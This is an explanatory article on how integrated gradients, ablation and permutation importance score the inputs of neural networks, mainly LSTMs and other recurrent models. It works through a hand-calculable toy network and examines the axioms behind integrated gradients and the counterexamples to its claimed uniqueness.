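# Integrated gradients, ablation and permutation importance: how they score the inputs of recurrent and other neural networks

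## Attribution scores and recurrent networks

An attribution score is a number that measures how much one input of a neural network, or one unit inside it, contributed to the network's output or accuracy. People calculate these scores to find out what a trained network relies on. For example, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) describe a network that predicts a medical condition from an image. Scores for the pixels could show a doctor which part of the image led to the prediction and help them allow for the network's weaknesses.

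Integrated gradients, ablation and permutation importance are three ways of calculating the scores. Integrated gradients averages the slopes of the output along a path from a reference input, the baseline, to the actual input. Ablation replaces part of the input and measures what changes. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values between examples and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. All three work on a trained network without altering it. They can give different scores for the same network, partly because each requires a decision about what counts as an absent input. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among its inputs, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that every such method relies on assumptions.

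### A trained network as a function

A trained network is a function that uses a fixed calculation to turn input numbers into an output. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, uses the example of a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels. Each pixel takes three numbers, so the network must map 30,000 numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat.

The calculation depends on weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts to lower a loss. The loss measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers, called targets. A common loss is the squared error. If the network outputs 0.7 and the target is 1, the loss on that example is 0.3² = 0.09. The loss over a dataset is the average over its examples.

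A gradient is the list of a function's slopes, one for each variable. If raising a variable by 0.01 raises the function by 0.03, the slope for that variable is about 3. Training uses the slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. Gradient descent moves every weight a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats. Attribution methods hold the weights fixed and usually take the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs.

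For a linear function, these slopes are enough to score the inputs. In y = 2·x_1 + 3·x_2, each unit of x_1 adds 2 to the output whatever the values of x_1 and x_2, so x_1 contributes 2·x_1. Neural networks are not linear, because between their weighted sums they apply activation functions that bend or flatten the result. Hanada shows that without these functions, a stack of layers collapses into a single linear layer. This nonlinearity makes networks powerful, but it also means that the slope at one input can be a poor guide to the slope at another.

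### Recurrent networks and the LSTM's gates

A recurrent network reads a sequence one time step at a time. Its input forms a grid, with a row for each feature and a column for each time step. A feature is one measured quantity, such as a sensor channel, and an entry is one feature at one time step. This invented hospital record has three features, three hourly steps and therefore nine entries:

| Feature | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
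| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 82 | 95 | 118 |
| Temperature (°C) | 36.9 | 37.4 | 38.6 |
| Oxygen saturation (%) | 98 | 97 | 93 |

The grids used in research are much larger. In *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019) worked with brain scans in which each feature is the activity of one brain region. They wanted a score for each region at each time step, because a region may matter at only some moments of a task. Their artificial test sequences had 100 features and 100 time steps, so each sequence needs 10,000 scores.

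From each step to the next the network carries a hidden state, a vector written h_t. Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation of Time-Series Deep Models*, give the basic update as

h_t = σ(W_in·x_t + W_rec·h_(t−1) + b)

where x_t is the grid's column at step t, the two W's are matrices of weights, b is a vector of constants and σ is an activation function. The weights are the same at every step, and the starting state h_0 is usually zero. If the output depends only on the last hidden state, an early entry can affect it only through the chain of hidden states in between.

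Basic recurrent networks typically lose information within about ten steps, according to Hanada, while a well-trained long short-term memory network (LSTM) can hold it for several hundred. The LSTM keeps a second vector for this purpose, the cell state c_t, and controls it with three gates. The network calculates each gate from the current input and the previous hidden state, and the result is always between 0 and 1. The forget gate f_t sets how much of the old cell state survives. The input gate i_t sets how much new content enters, and the output gate o_t how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state. With c̃_t for the new content on offer, which lies between −1 and 1, the update is

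c_t = f_t·c_(t−1) + i_t·c̃_t

and it applies to each component of the vector separately. Suppose one component holds 2 and the new content is −1. With a forget gate of 0.9 and an input gate of 0.1, the component becomes 1.7, so most of the old content survives. With the two gate values swapped it becomes −0.7, and the new content dominates.

The gates complicate attribution. An entry can add content to the cell, but it can also open or close a gate on content that other entries supplied, so it may matter a great deal without adding any content itself.

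Hochreiter and Schmidhuber proposed the LSTM in the 1990s, and Gers and colleagues added the forget gate in 2000. Transformers, which process all positions of a text in parallel, overtook LSTMs in language modelling after 2017, but *xLSTM* (Pöppel, Prudnikova and colleagues, 2024) reports that LSTMs are still used for flood warnings and the magnetic control of nuclear fusion. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists Mamba and TTT as popular recurrent architectures, and both compute each new hidden state from the previous one and the current input.

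### Three questions about the same network

Suppose a recurrent network reads the hospital record above and outputs a risk of 0.9. A doctor may ask why the output is 0.9 rather than its value for a neutral record. To answer this, integrated gradients divide the difference between the two outputs among the nine entries. The doctor may instead ask what the risk would have been with part of the record replaced, such as the last temperature or the whole heart-rate row. Ablation replaces that part and runs the network again. Someone auditing the network for the whole hospital may ask how much of its accuracy over all patients depends on the oxygen readings. Permutation importance shuffles those readings between patients and measures the rise in the loss. According to *Algorithm Descriptions*, part of the documentation for the attribution library Captum, permuting a feature gives meaningful scores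 only for a batch of several examples, whereas the library's other methods can work with one.

The doctor wants a local score, which concerns a single example, and the auditor wants a global score, which concerns a dataset. A feature can rank high on one and low on the other. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (2022) gives the example of a feature that records whether a person carries a lighter. People who carry lighters are more likely to smoke, so the feature may be important over the whole dataset, but it can make the prediction worse for someone who carries a lighter and does not smoke.

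Researchers sometimes turn local scores into a global one by averaging their absolute values, as *The Berkelmans-Pries Feature Importance Method* (2023) describes. Without the absolute values, scores of +1 and −1 would average to zero, although the feature moved both outputs. The average measures how strongly a feature moves the outputs, but a feature can move them a lot without making them more accurate.

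*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 methods partly by what each one measures, such as the prediction for one example, the loss on that prediction, or the loss over a dataset. Occlusion, a form of ablation that sets inputs to zero, measures the prediction, while permutation tests measure the loss over the dataset. CXPlain also sets inputs to zero but measures the loss on a single prediction, so how to remove an input and what to measure are separate choices.

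An input's score can change sign depending on whether it measures the effect on the network's output or on its loss. Suppose the network gives a non-smoker who carries a lighter a disease risk of 0.6, which falls to 0.1 when the lighter is removed from the record. The true target is 0. The lighter's output-based score is +0.5, because it raised the risk by that much. Its loss-based score is −0.35, because removing it lowers the squared error from 0.36 to 0.01. Both scores are correct, but only the loss-based one requires knowing the true target.

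### The toy network

A network small enough to calculate by hand makes it easier to compare the methods. The toy network reads one feature over three time steps, and its hidden state is a single number:

h_t = 0.5·h_(t−1) + x_t, with h_0 = 0

y = min(1, h_3)

At each step the network halves its hidden state and adds the new entry. This is the LSTM's cell update with the forget gate fixed at 0.5, the input gate fixed at 1 and the entry itself as the new content. The output y is the last hidden state, capped at 1. Expanding the steps gives h_3 = 0.25·x_1 + 0.5·x_2 + x_3, so earlier entries have less weight.

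The dataset has two sequences:

| Sequence | Entries x_1, x_2, x_3 | Hidden states h_1, h_2, h_3 | Output y | Target |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 4, 0, 1 | 4, 2, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

The network gets both sequences exactly right, so its squared error is zero and any odd score must come from the scoring method, not from a fault in the network. Sundararajan and colleagues found these two sources of error hard to tell apart in real networks.

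### The gradient score and outputs that level off

The simplest attribution score is the gradient score, which is the slope of the output with respect to an entry of the input, measured at that input. Zhao and colleagues define an entry's importance as the absolute value of this slope, and a plot of these values over the pixels of an image is called a saliency map. The gradient score is the entry's coefficient in a linear approximation of the network around the input.

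Gradient scores fail completely on sequence A. The slope of y with respect to x_1 is the slope of min(1, h_3) multiplied by 0.25, the rate at which x_1 feeds into h_3. For x_2 and x_3 the multipliers are 0.5 and 1. In sequence A, h_3 is 2, well above the cap of 1, which makes the slope of min(1, h_3) and all three scores 0. Something in A made the output 1 rather than the 0 it is for B, but no entry gets credit for it. Sequence B, which contains only zeros, gets scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, because its h_3 is below the cap, where the slope is 1.

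The zeros are correct as slopes, because a small change to any entry of A leaves the output at 1. They mislead only when someone reads them as shares of credit. Sundararajan and colleagues make the same point with the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The function equals min(1, x), and they evaluate it at x = 2, the value of h_3 for sequence A. They propose a requirement called sensitivity, which says that if an input differs from the baseline in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a non-zero score. In the toy network, gradient scores violate this requirement for the sequence (0, 0, 2), which differs from B only in x_3. The change raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient score of x_3 is 0.

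An output can also be flat because it has not yet begun to rise. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example ReLU(x_1 + x_2 − 2) at the point (0, 0). Both slopes are zero there, but increasing either input past 2 would raise the output. A zero slope at one point therefore does not show that a feature is unimportant.

The exact zeros depend on the sharp corner in the toy network's output, but a smooth curve only reduces the problem. With tanh(h_3) in place of min(1, h_3), the output for A is 0.964 and the gradient scores are about 0.018, 0.035 and 0.071. These are small for an output so close to its maximum. They also give x_2 twice the score of x_1, although x_2 is 0 and x_1 contributed half of h_3, because a slope doesn't measure how large an entry is. Multiplying each slope by its entry's value, a variant known as gradient × input, gives x_2 a score of zero. It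 doesn't help with the original network, where every slope is already zero.

Large networks level off too. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) reports a test on Inception, an image-recognition network, that scaled the brightness of all pixels from zero up to their actual values. The output flattened for every image, and for most of them by about 20% of full brightness. The activity of intermediate layers flattened as well, so the effect does not come only from the last layer, which turns the network's results into probabilities. Similarly, if all the entries of sequence A grow from zero together, the toy network's output reaches 1 when they are at half their size and then stops changing. Inception is not recurrent, so the test does not show how often this happens in an LSTM. But the functions inside an LSTM's gates do flatten at both ends, and slopes can shrink further on their way back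 through many time steps.

To give A's entries nonzero scores, a method must evaluate the network on inputs other than A. Integrated gradients measures slopes along the path from the baseline to A. Ablation and permutation importance compare the network's results on inputs that are some distance apart, without using slopes.

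## How integrated gradients are calculated

The path that integrated gradients (IG) follows is a straight line from the baseline x' to the input x. Sundararajan and colleagues give the score of entry i as

IG_i = (x_i − x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂x_i(x' + α·(x − x')) dα

Here F is the network's output, ∂F/∂x_i is its slope with respect to entry i, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the average slope along the line, so the score is that average multiplied by the entry's change from baseline to input. In a linear function the slope is the same everywhere, so with a zero baseline the score is the coefficient times the entry.

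The toy network shows what the averaging adds. Take sequence A, (4, 0, 1), with a baseline of zeros. All the entries grow together as α rises:

| α | Sequence | h_3 | Output y | Slopes for x_1, x_2, x_3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.25 | 1, 0, 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25, 0.5, 1 |
| 0.75 | 3, 0, 0.75 | 1.5 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 | 4, 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

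The output reaches its cap at α = 0.5. The slopes are 0.25, 0.5 and 1 for the first half of the line and zero for the second half, so their averages are 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5. Multiplying these averages by the entries' changes from baseline, which are 4, 0 and 1, gives scores of 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The gradient score was zero for all three entries because it used only the last row of the table. IG gives x_1 and x_3 equal scores because each supplies half of h_3, and it gives x_2 zero because x_2 stays at its baseline value.

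### The algorithm

For most networks nobody can write down the integral, so software replaces it with an average over m points on the line:

IG_i ≈ (x_i − x'_i) · (1/m) · Σ_(k=1…m) ∂F/∂x_i(x' + (k/m)·(x − x'))

The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a baseline and a single output number to explain. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, this is usually the score of one class.
2. Build m intermediate inputs, x' + (k/m)·(x − x') for k = 1 to m.
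3. Run the network on each one and calculate the slope of the output with respect to every entry.
4. Average each entry's m slopes.
5. Multiply each average by x_i − x'_i.
6. Add up the scores and compare the total with F(x) − F(x'). If they differ by too much, increase m and start again from step 2.

Step 3 calculates the slopes for all entries at once, using the same backpropagation routine as training. A sequence with 10,000 entries therefore needs no more gradient calculations than one with nine, although each calculation takes longer.

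### Completeness and the check in step 6

Step 6 relies on completeness, the property that the scores add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The proof follows the output along the line. Let g(α) = F(x' + α·(x − x')), so that g(0) is the output at the baseline and g(1) the output at the input. By the chain rule, the slope of g is the sum of the contributions from all the entries:

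g'(α) = Σ_i (x_i − x'_i) · ∂F/∂x_i(x' + α·(x − x'))

The fundamental theorem of calculus says that the integral of g' from 0 to 1 is g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the sum of the IG scores. So

Σ_i IG_i = F(x) − F(x')

For sequence A, 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 − 0.

Completeness means that the scores are in the same unit as the output, so a score of 0.5 is half a unit of output. It also allows a user to add up the scores of a group of entries. Sundararajan and colleagues did this for a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms accounted for 46% of the prediction and all other pairs for −3%. In the hospital record, the three heart-rate scores would add up to a score for heart rate.

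The proof needs a stricter condition on F than the 2017 paper states, which is only that F be continuous and have slopes almost everywhere. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) gives Cantor's staircase as a counterexample to the theorem under that condition. This function climbs continuously from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero at almost every point, so IG would give a score of 0 for a change of 1. Lerma and Lucas repair the proof by requiring that the output change by no more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, which rules out the staircase, and that the slopes exist at almost every point of the path itself.

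Ordinary network components can fail the second condition. The function max(x_1, x_2) has no slope with respect to either entry anywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), because the two entries are always equal there. Software still returns scores, but they depend on how the function is written. If the software sets ReLU's slope at zero to 0, writing the function as ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + x_2 gives scores of 0 and 1, while writing it as ReLU(x_2 − x_1) + x_1 gives 1 and 0. Both pairs add up to the correct total, so the check in step 6 does not reveal the problem. The toy network also has a corner, but its path crosses it at a single point, which does not affect the integral.

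The check does catch many programming mistakes. A notebook by Potts (2022) for a Stanford course has a short IG loop that calculates the intermediate inputs as (x' + k/m)·(x − x') instead of x' + (k/m)·(x − x'). The two expressions are equal for the zero baseline that Potts uses, but not in general. For F = x² with a baseline of 1 and an input of 3, the first expression gives a score of about 12, while the output changes by 8.

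### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value. The toy network needs more than 20 because its slope drops suddenly. With m = 4, only the point at α = 0.25, before the corner, adds to the scores if the software counts the slope at the corner as zero. The scores are then 0.25, 0 and 0.25, half their correct values. The total, which should be 1, is 0.9 with 20 steps, 0.96 with 50 and 0.98 with 100.

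The error depends on where the points lie as well as how many there are. Four points in the middle of their intervals, at α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875, give the toy network's scores exactly, because two of them fall on each side of the corner. *Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) derives an approximate bound on the error for unevenly spaced points. Each interval adds to the bound half its squared width times the rate at which the slope is changing there. Wide intervals add little where the slope is steady, and the paper's algorithm chooses the points that minimise the bound.

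If a network consists of linear pieces, its gradient is constant within each piece, so the integral can be calculated exactly as a weighted sum of finitely many gradients, as *SyReNN* (2021) explains. The toy network has two pieces on its path, each with weight 0.5. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh (2019) used exact values to test the usual rules of thumb for choosing the number of steps and found relative errors of 25–45%. The exact method doesn't work for a standard LSTM because its gates are smooth curves.

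The recommended 5% tolerance applies only to the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap in the completeness check equals the numerical error in the integral of g'. That integral combines all the entries, so errors in individual scores can cancel. For F = x_1² − x_2² with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), the exact scores are 1 and −1. With four steps, the approximation gives 1.25 and −1.25, so both scores are off by 25% even though their total of 0 is exactly right.

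A safer test is to increase the number of steps, m, and check whether the individual scores change. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) reports a similar test on an image network, but it scores pathways through the network instead of inputs. It compares each contribution with its value at 512 steps, using 1,012 images of one class. At 64 steps, the differences were at most a hundredth of a typical contribution.

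Language models tend to need more steps. Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) report in *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients* that the step count can drastically change a language model's scores, and they recommend setting it separately for each example. Their Japanese-language paper, *Integrated Gradientsにおける理想の積分ステップ数はインスタンス毎に異なる*, reports that the common ways of setting the step count use more steps than necessary for over half of the examples and too few for some. *XU-RS* (2026) scores a prompt to a language model against 128 baselines, using 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 for the other five, for a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations.

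### Sequences and words

In a recurrent network, an early entry's slope passes back through every later time step. While the toy network is below its cap, the slope for x_1 is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, where the factors are the effects of x_1 on h_1, h_1 on h_2 and h_2 on h_3. In an LSTM, these factors change along the path because they depend on the gates, which depend on the input. IG needs a forward and a backward pass through the whole sequence at each of the m points.

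Text needs one more step because there are no intermediate values between words. Language networks first turn each word into an embedding, a vector of numbers, and IG moves along a line from the baseline embedding to the word's embedding. Each number in the vector gets its own score, and their sum is the word's score. Suppose a word has the embedding (0.5, −0.2), the baseline is zero and the average slopes are 1 and 0.5. The two numbers score 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and −0.2 × 0.5 = −0.1, so the word scores 0.4. The word scores still add up to the change in the output.

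Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to Google's LSTM-based translation system. They scored how much each input word contributed to the probability of each piece of the output, using a baseline that set every embedding to zero except those of the start and end markers. When the system translated "good morning ladies and gentlemen" as "Guten Morgen Damen und Herren", most of the credit for "und" went to "and", and most of the credit for "Morgen" to "morning". Approximating the integral took 100 to 1,000 steps, which the researchers attributed to the network being highly nonlinear. Their evidence for the scores was that the scores made intuitive sense, but this doesn't rule out that the network may have produced "Morgen" partly because "Guten" came before it.

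Some published word scores are adjusted IG scores. Potts's notebook sums over the embedding as above, then subtracts the average word score and divides by the overall size of the scores. The displayed scores therefore add up to zero, whatever the network's output. If three words score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, subtracting the average leaves 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so the third word appears to have lowered the output even though it raised it.

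### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues argued for IG mainly from axioms, properties that they thought any good attribution method should have. Applied to single entries, they are:

- **Sensitivity (a):** the requirement that gradient scores violate, that an entry gets a non-zero score if changing it alone changes the output.
- **Sensitivity (b)**, also known as dummy: an entry that never affects the output gets a score of zero.
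- **Implementation invariance:** two networks that give the same output for every input get the same scores.
- **Linearity:** if a network's output is a weighted sum of two other networks' outputs, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.
- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.
- **Symmetry:** if swapping two entries never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

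IG has all six properties wherever its integral exists. Most follow directly from the formula. For instance, slopes depend only on the function a network computes, so two networks that compute the same function get the same scores. The 2017 paper shows that DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which pass scores back through a network layer by layer, lack this property.

The paper also makes a stronger claim, that IG is in a sense the only method with these properties. The argument has two stages. First, any method with implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness must be a path method. Path methods add up slopes as IG does, but may take any route from the baseline to the input. On sequence A, a route that raises x_1 to 4 before changing x_3 gives x_1 the whole score of 1, because the output is already at its cap when x_3 starts to change. Second, among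 path methods, only IG's straight line respects symmetry. The paper allows one exception, since averages over several paths, such as Shapley values, also satisfy the axioms.

### Where the uniqueness claim fails

The first stage relies on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about sharing costs. Several parties each demand some amount of a service, F is the total cost of meeting all the demands, and the theorem describes the acceptable ways to divide that cost. IG corresponds to a cost-sharing rule that Aumann and Shapley proposed in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues stated that cost sharing and attribution were mathematically the same problem and gave no separate proof for networks.

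Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found important differences between sharing costs and scoring a network's inputs. Friedman assumes that the cost never falls when someone demands more, and that nobody's share is negative. Both assumptions are reasonable for bills, but a network's estimate of risk may well fall as a patient's oxygen saturation rises, and completeness then requires some negative scores.

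Without those assumptions the claim is false, and their counterexample is small enough to check by hand. Let F = x_1·x_2, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0). Instead of going straight, the path makes a detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1):

- From (0, 0) to (0, 1), x_2 rises while x_1 is 0. The output stays at 0 and nobody gets credit.
- From (0, 1) to (1, 1), x_1 rises while x_2 is 1. The output rises by 1, which goes to x_1.
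- From (1, 1) to (1, 0), x_2 falls back while x_1 is 1. The output falls by 1, which goes to x_2.

The scores, 1 and −1, add up to 0, which is the correct difference, and the method satisfies all four axioms of the first stage. But Friedman's theorem covers only averages of monotone paths, along which no entry reverses direction. Since x_1·x_2 never falls as its entries rise from zero, every step of a monotone path would add a non-negative amount to a score, so no average of such paths can produce −1. IG gives both entries a score of zero.

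The same detour shows that completeness does not guarantee sensitivity (a), contrary to the 2017 paper. If the function is instead F = x_1·(1 − x_2), the output is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, and only x_1 differs between them. But along the detour, the output changes only on the last leg, where x_2 changes, so x_2 gets a score of 1 and x_1 gets 0. Lundstrom and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for monotone paths, including IG's straight line, because an entry with the same value at both ends of such a path never changes along it.

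Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first stage by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity: if the output never falls as entries move from their baseline values towards their input values, no score may be negative. The detour breaks this rule. When the new axiom replaces Friedman's assumptions, the averages of monotone path methods are the only methods that satisfy it together with completeness, linearity and sensitivity (b). The proof covers smooth networks, and a second theorem extends the result to networks with ReLU and max functions under a technical condition. Lundstrom and colleagues left open whether the original axioms alone force a method to be some average of paths, monotone or not. *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, still applies Friedman's theorem to neural networks without the new axiom.

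The second stage has a gap too, because the symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable entries start and end at the same values as each other. Otherwise, the path can curve. Lerma and Lucas give a rule that follows the straight line when the entries match and a curve when they don't. For the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1), their curve is x_1 = t² + t and x_2 = t², with t running from 0 to 1. If F = x_1·x_2, the scores are about 0.83 and 1.17, while IG gives 1 and 1. Both pairs add up to 2, and both methods satisfy the symmetry axiom as the 2017 paper words it. Lerma and Lucas call their rule artificial and see no reason to prefer it to a straight line. Simplicity is a sensible reason to choose IG, but it doesn't prove that IG is the only method that satisfies the axioms.

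### Axioms that do single out integrated gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, prove that other sets of axioms leave IG as the only option. They had posted a first version in 2023, in which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also report that strengthening the symmetry axiom is not enough by itself. The four sets are:

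| Methods considered | Axioms that leave only IG |
| --- | --- |
| Methods that use a single monotone path | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All methods with a baseline | Linearity, completeness, sensitivity (b), symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth networks | A rule for dividing products of powers, continuity |

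Affine scale invariance means that changing units, such as from Fahrenheit to Celsius, does not change the scores. Proportionality requires the scores to be proportional to the entries when the output depends only on the sum of the entries and the baseline is zero. Symmetric monotonicity applies when one function's slope in one entry is at least as large as another function's slope in another entry, everywhere between baseline and input. The first entry must then get at least as high a score per unit of change from the baseline. Networks with ReLU functions need a version of this axiom that does not assume slopes exist everywhere.

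Two of these axioms, together with completeness, are enough to score the toy network without an integral. Measuring each entry by what it adds to h_3 only changes the units. Sequence A then becomes (1, 0, 1), and the output depends only on the sum of the entries. By proportionality, the scores are c, 0 and c for some number c, and completeness makes c equal to 0.5.

The rule for products is easier to dispute. For x_1¹⁰⁰·x_2 with a zero baseline and the input (2, 2), IG gives x_1 a hundred times as much credit as x_2, because x_1 appears a hundred times in the product. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find that equitable, though they concede that proportionality looks more natural for dividing money than for explaining networks. Someone who cares that the output would be zero if either input were zero could reasonably want an equal split. These theorems are sound, but people can still disagree about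 which axioms a method should satisfy.

### What the axioms do not establish

Sundararajan and colleagues used axioms because every experiment they could think of mixed up errors from unnatural test inputs, a faulty network and a faulty attribution method. Their conclusion that the axiomatic approach rules out a faulty attribution method is too strong, because integrating along the detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) satisfies the axioms of their first stage and still gives −1 to an entry that has the same value in the baseline and the input.

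The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use, or require that the network was trained on inputs like those on the path. IG satisfies completeness for any baseline, including a badly chosen one. As Sarpong and Commey point out, such properties are theorems about the method and hold for every dataset and architecture. These properties therefore can't provide evidence that the scores are useful for a particular network.

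Sensitivity (b) gives a score of zero to entries that the network ignores, which are not necessarily the entries that carry no information about the target. Potts trained a small non-recurrent network on artificial data with three informative features and two that were pure noise. The average IG scores were 0.65, 0.67 and 0.71 for the informative features and −0.02 and −0.01 for the noise. This is a good result, although positive and negative scores can cancel in such averages. No axiom guaranteed it, because the network could have learned to rely on the noise, and high scores for the noise would then have been correct.

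IG scores do not show how entries interact, a limit noted in the 2017 paper. For example, with a zero baseline and the input (1, 1), IG gives each entry a score of 0.5 for both x_1·x_2 and (x_1 + x_2)/2. But setting either entry to 0 reduces the product to 0 and the average to 0.5.

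## How ablation scores an input

Ablation scores a part S of the input x, which may be one entry or many, by how far the output falls without it:

score(S) = F(x) − F(x without S)

Here "x without S" is a copy of x with the entries in S set to their baseline values and the others unchanged. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* lists zero as the usual baseline, though zero is not always a sensible way to represent absence. If replacing the last temperature with a neutral value lowers the hospital network's predicted risk from 0.9 to 0.6, that reading scores 0.3.

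The calculation goes as follows.

1. Choose a baseline, the number to explain and the parts of the input to test.
2. Run the network on x and record the result.
3. Copy x, give one part its baseline values and run the network on the copy.
4. Subtract the new result from the recorded one to get the part's score.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for every other part, starting from the original x each time.

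Ablation takes p + 1 forward passes to test p parts of an input. Scoring every entry separately in a sequence of 10,000 entries therefore takes 10,001 passes, while integrated gradients with 50 steps needs only 50 forward and 50 backward passes. Ablating 100 whole features takes only 101 passes. If a recurrent network reads only forwards, software can resume from the replaced time step, because the earlier hidden states do not change. Ablation also works on a network that the user can run but not inspect, because it uses no gradients.

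### From grey squares to erased words

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object in a picture or relying on the surroundings. They slid a grey square across the picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the probability fell sharply when the square covered the dog's face. When the square covered the face but not a ball in the picture, the most probable class became "tennis ball".

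Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and measured the effect on three networks that predict a review's sentiment: a basic recurrent network, an LSTM and a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions. A word's score was the rise in the loss divided by the original loss, averaged over the test sentences that contained the word. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign from the scores they report.) "Greatest" scored 9.5 in the bidirectional LSTM, 5.6 in the LSTM and 0.7 in the basic network. Li and colleagues suggest that an LSTM's gates help it focus on words that indicate sentiment.

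Dividing by the original loss is another possible explanation. With the usual logarithmic loss, a fall in the correct label's probability from 0.99 to 0.59 gives a score of about 51, while an equal fall from 0.6 to 0.2 gives about 2. A network that is more confident when it is right will therefore tend to get higher scores, even if erasing a word changes its probabilities no more than it changes another network's.

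### Choices that change the score

Even without that division, a score depends on which number the user measures. Zeiler and Fergus recorded both the class probability and the activity of a group of hidden units. In a picture of a car, these units responded most to the text on the car, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. Measuring the loss instead of the output can reverse a score's sign, as with the smoker's lighter. Researchers who measure the loss usually subtract in the opposite order, so that a positive score means the part helped.

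Signed scores also show which parts of an input mislead the network. Li and colleagues found that erasing "revelatory" from the negative review "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams" reduced the bidirectional LSTM's loss by 90%. They used such cases to identify what confuses the network, such as praise in a sentence that is negative overall. Absolute scores would not distinguish words that mislead the network from words that help it.

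In a sequence, removing an entry can also mean deleting its time step, which moves earlier entries closer to the output. Given (0.8, 0, 0), the toy network outputs 0.2. Replacing x_2 with zero changes nothing because it is already zero, but deleting it leaves (0.8, 0) and doubles the output to 0.4. So x_2 scores 0 under replacement and −0.2 under deletion.

The user must also decide how much to remove at once. In the hospital record, this could be a single reading, the whole heart-rate row, everything recorded at step 3, or a window of consecutive steps. Captum slides a window over the input and gives each entry the average score of the windows that contain it. The window's size affects the scores. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) covered parts of an image with grey squares of several sizes,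 and only the larger squares produced scores that concentrated on the main subject. This is probably because a small square leaves enough of the object visible for the network to recognise it.

### When one entry can stand in for another

The toy network shows the same effect in its simplest form. In sequence A, (4, 0, 1), x_1 and x_3 each add 1 to h_3, and the output needs only 1 to reach its cap. With zeros as the baseline:

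- Removing x_1 leaves (0, 0, 1). Now h_3 is 1 and the output is still 1, so x_1 scores 0.
- Removing x_3 leaves (4, 0, 0). Again h_3 is 1 and the output is 1, so x_3 scores 0.
- Removing both leaves (0, 0, 0). The output falls to 0, so the pair scores 1.

Each of the two entries makes the other unnecessary, so someone who ablated the entries one at a time would conclude that nothing in A matters, even though removing both would make the output 0. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give a nearly identical example, with two inputs of 1 and an output that levels off once their sum reaches 1. They warn that ablation may underestimate the importance of such inputs.

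The scores of single entries can also add up to more than the score for removing them together. In the product x_1·x_2 with both entries at 1, each entry scores 1, for a sum of 2, but the pair scores only 1. Ablation therefore lacks completeness, and a user cannot find the score of a whole heart-rate row by adding up the scores of its readings. The user has to remove the row and run the network again.

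Another way to see the redundancy is to start from the baseline and add entries to it, a calculation that Covert and colleagues describe as the reverse of removing them:

| Part of sequence A | Fall in output when removed from A | Rise in output when added to zeros |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x_1 | 0 | 1 |
| x_2 | 0 | 0 |
| x_3 | 0 | 1 |
| x_1 and x_3 | 1 | 1 |

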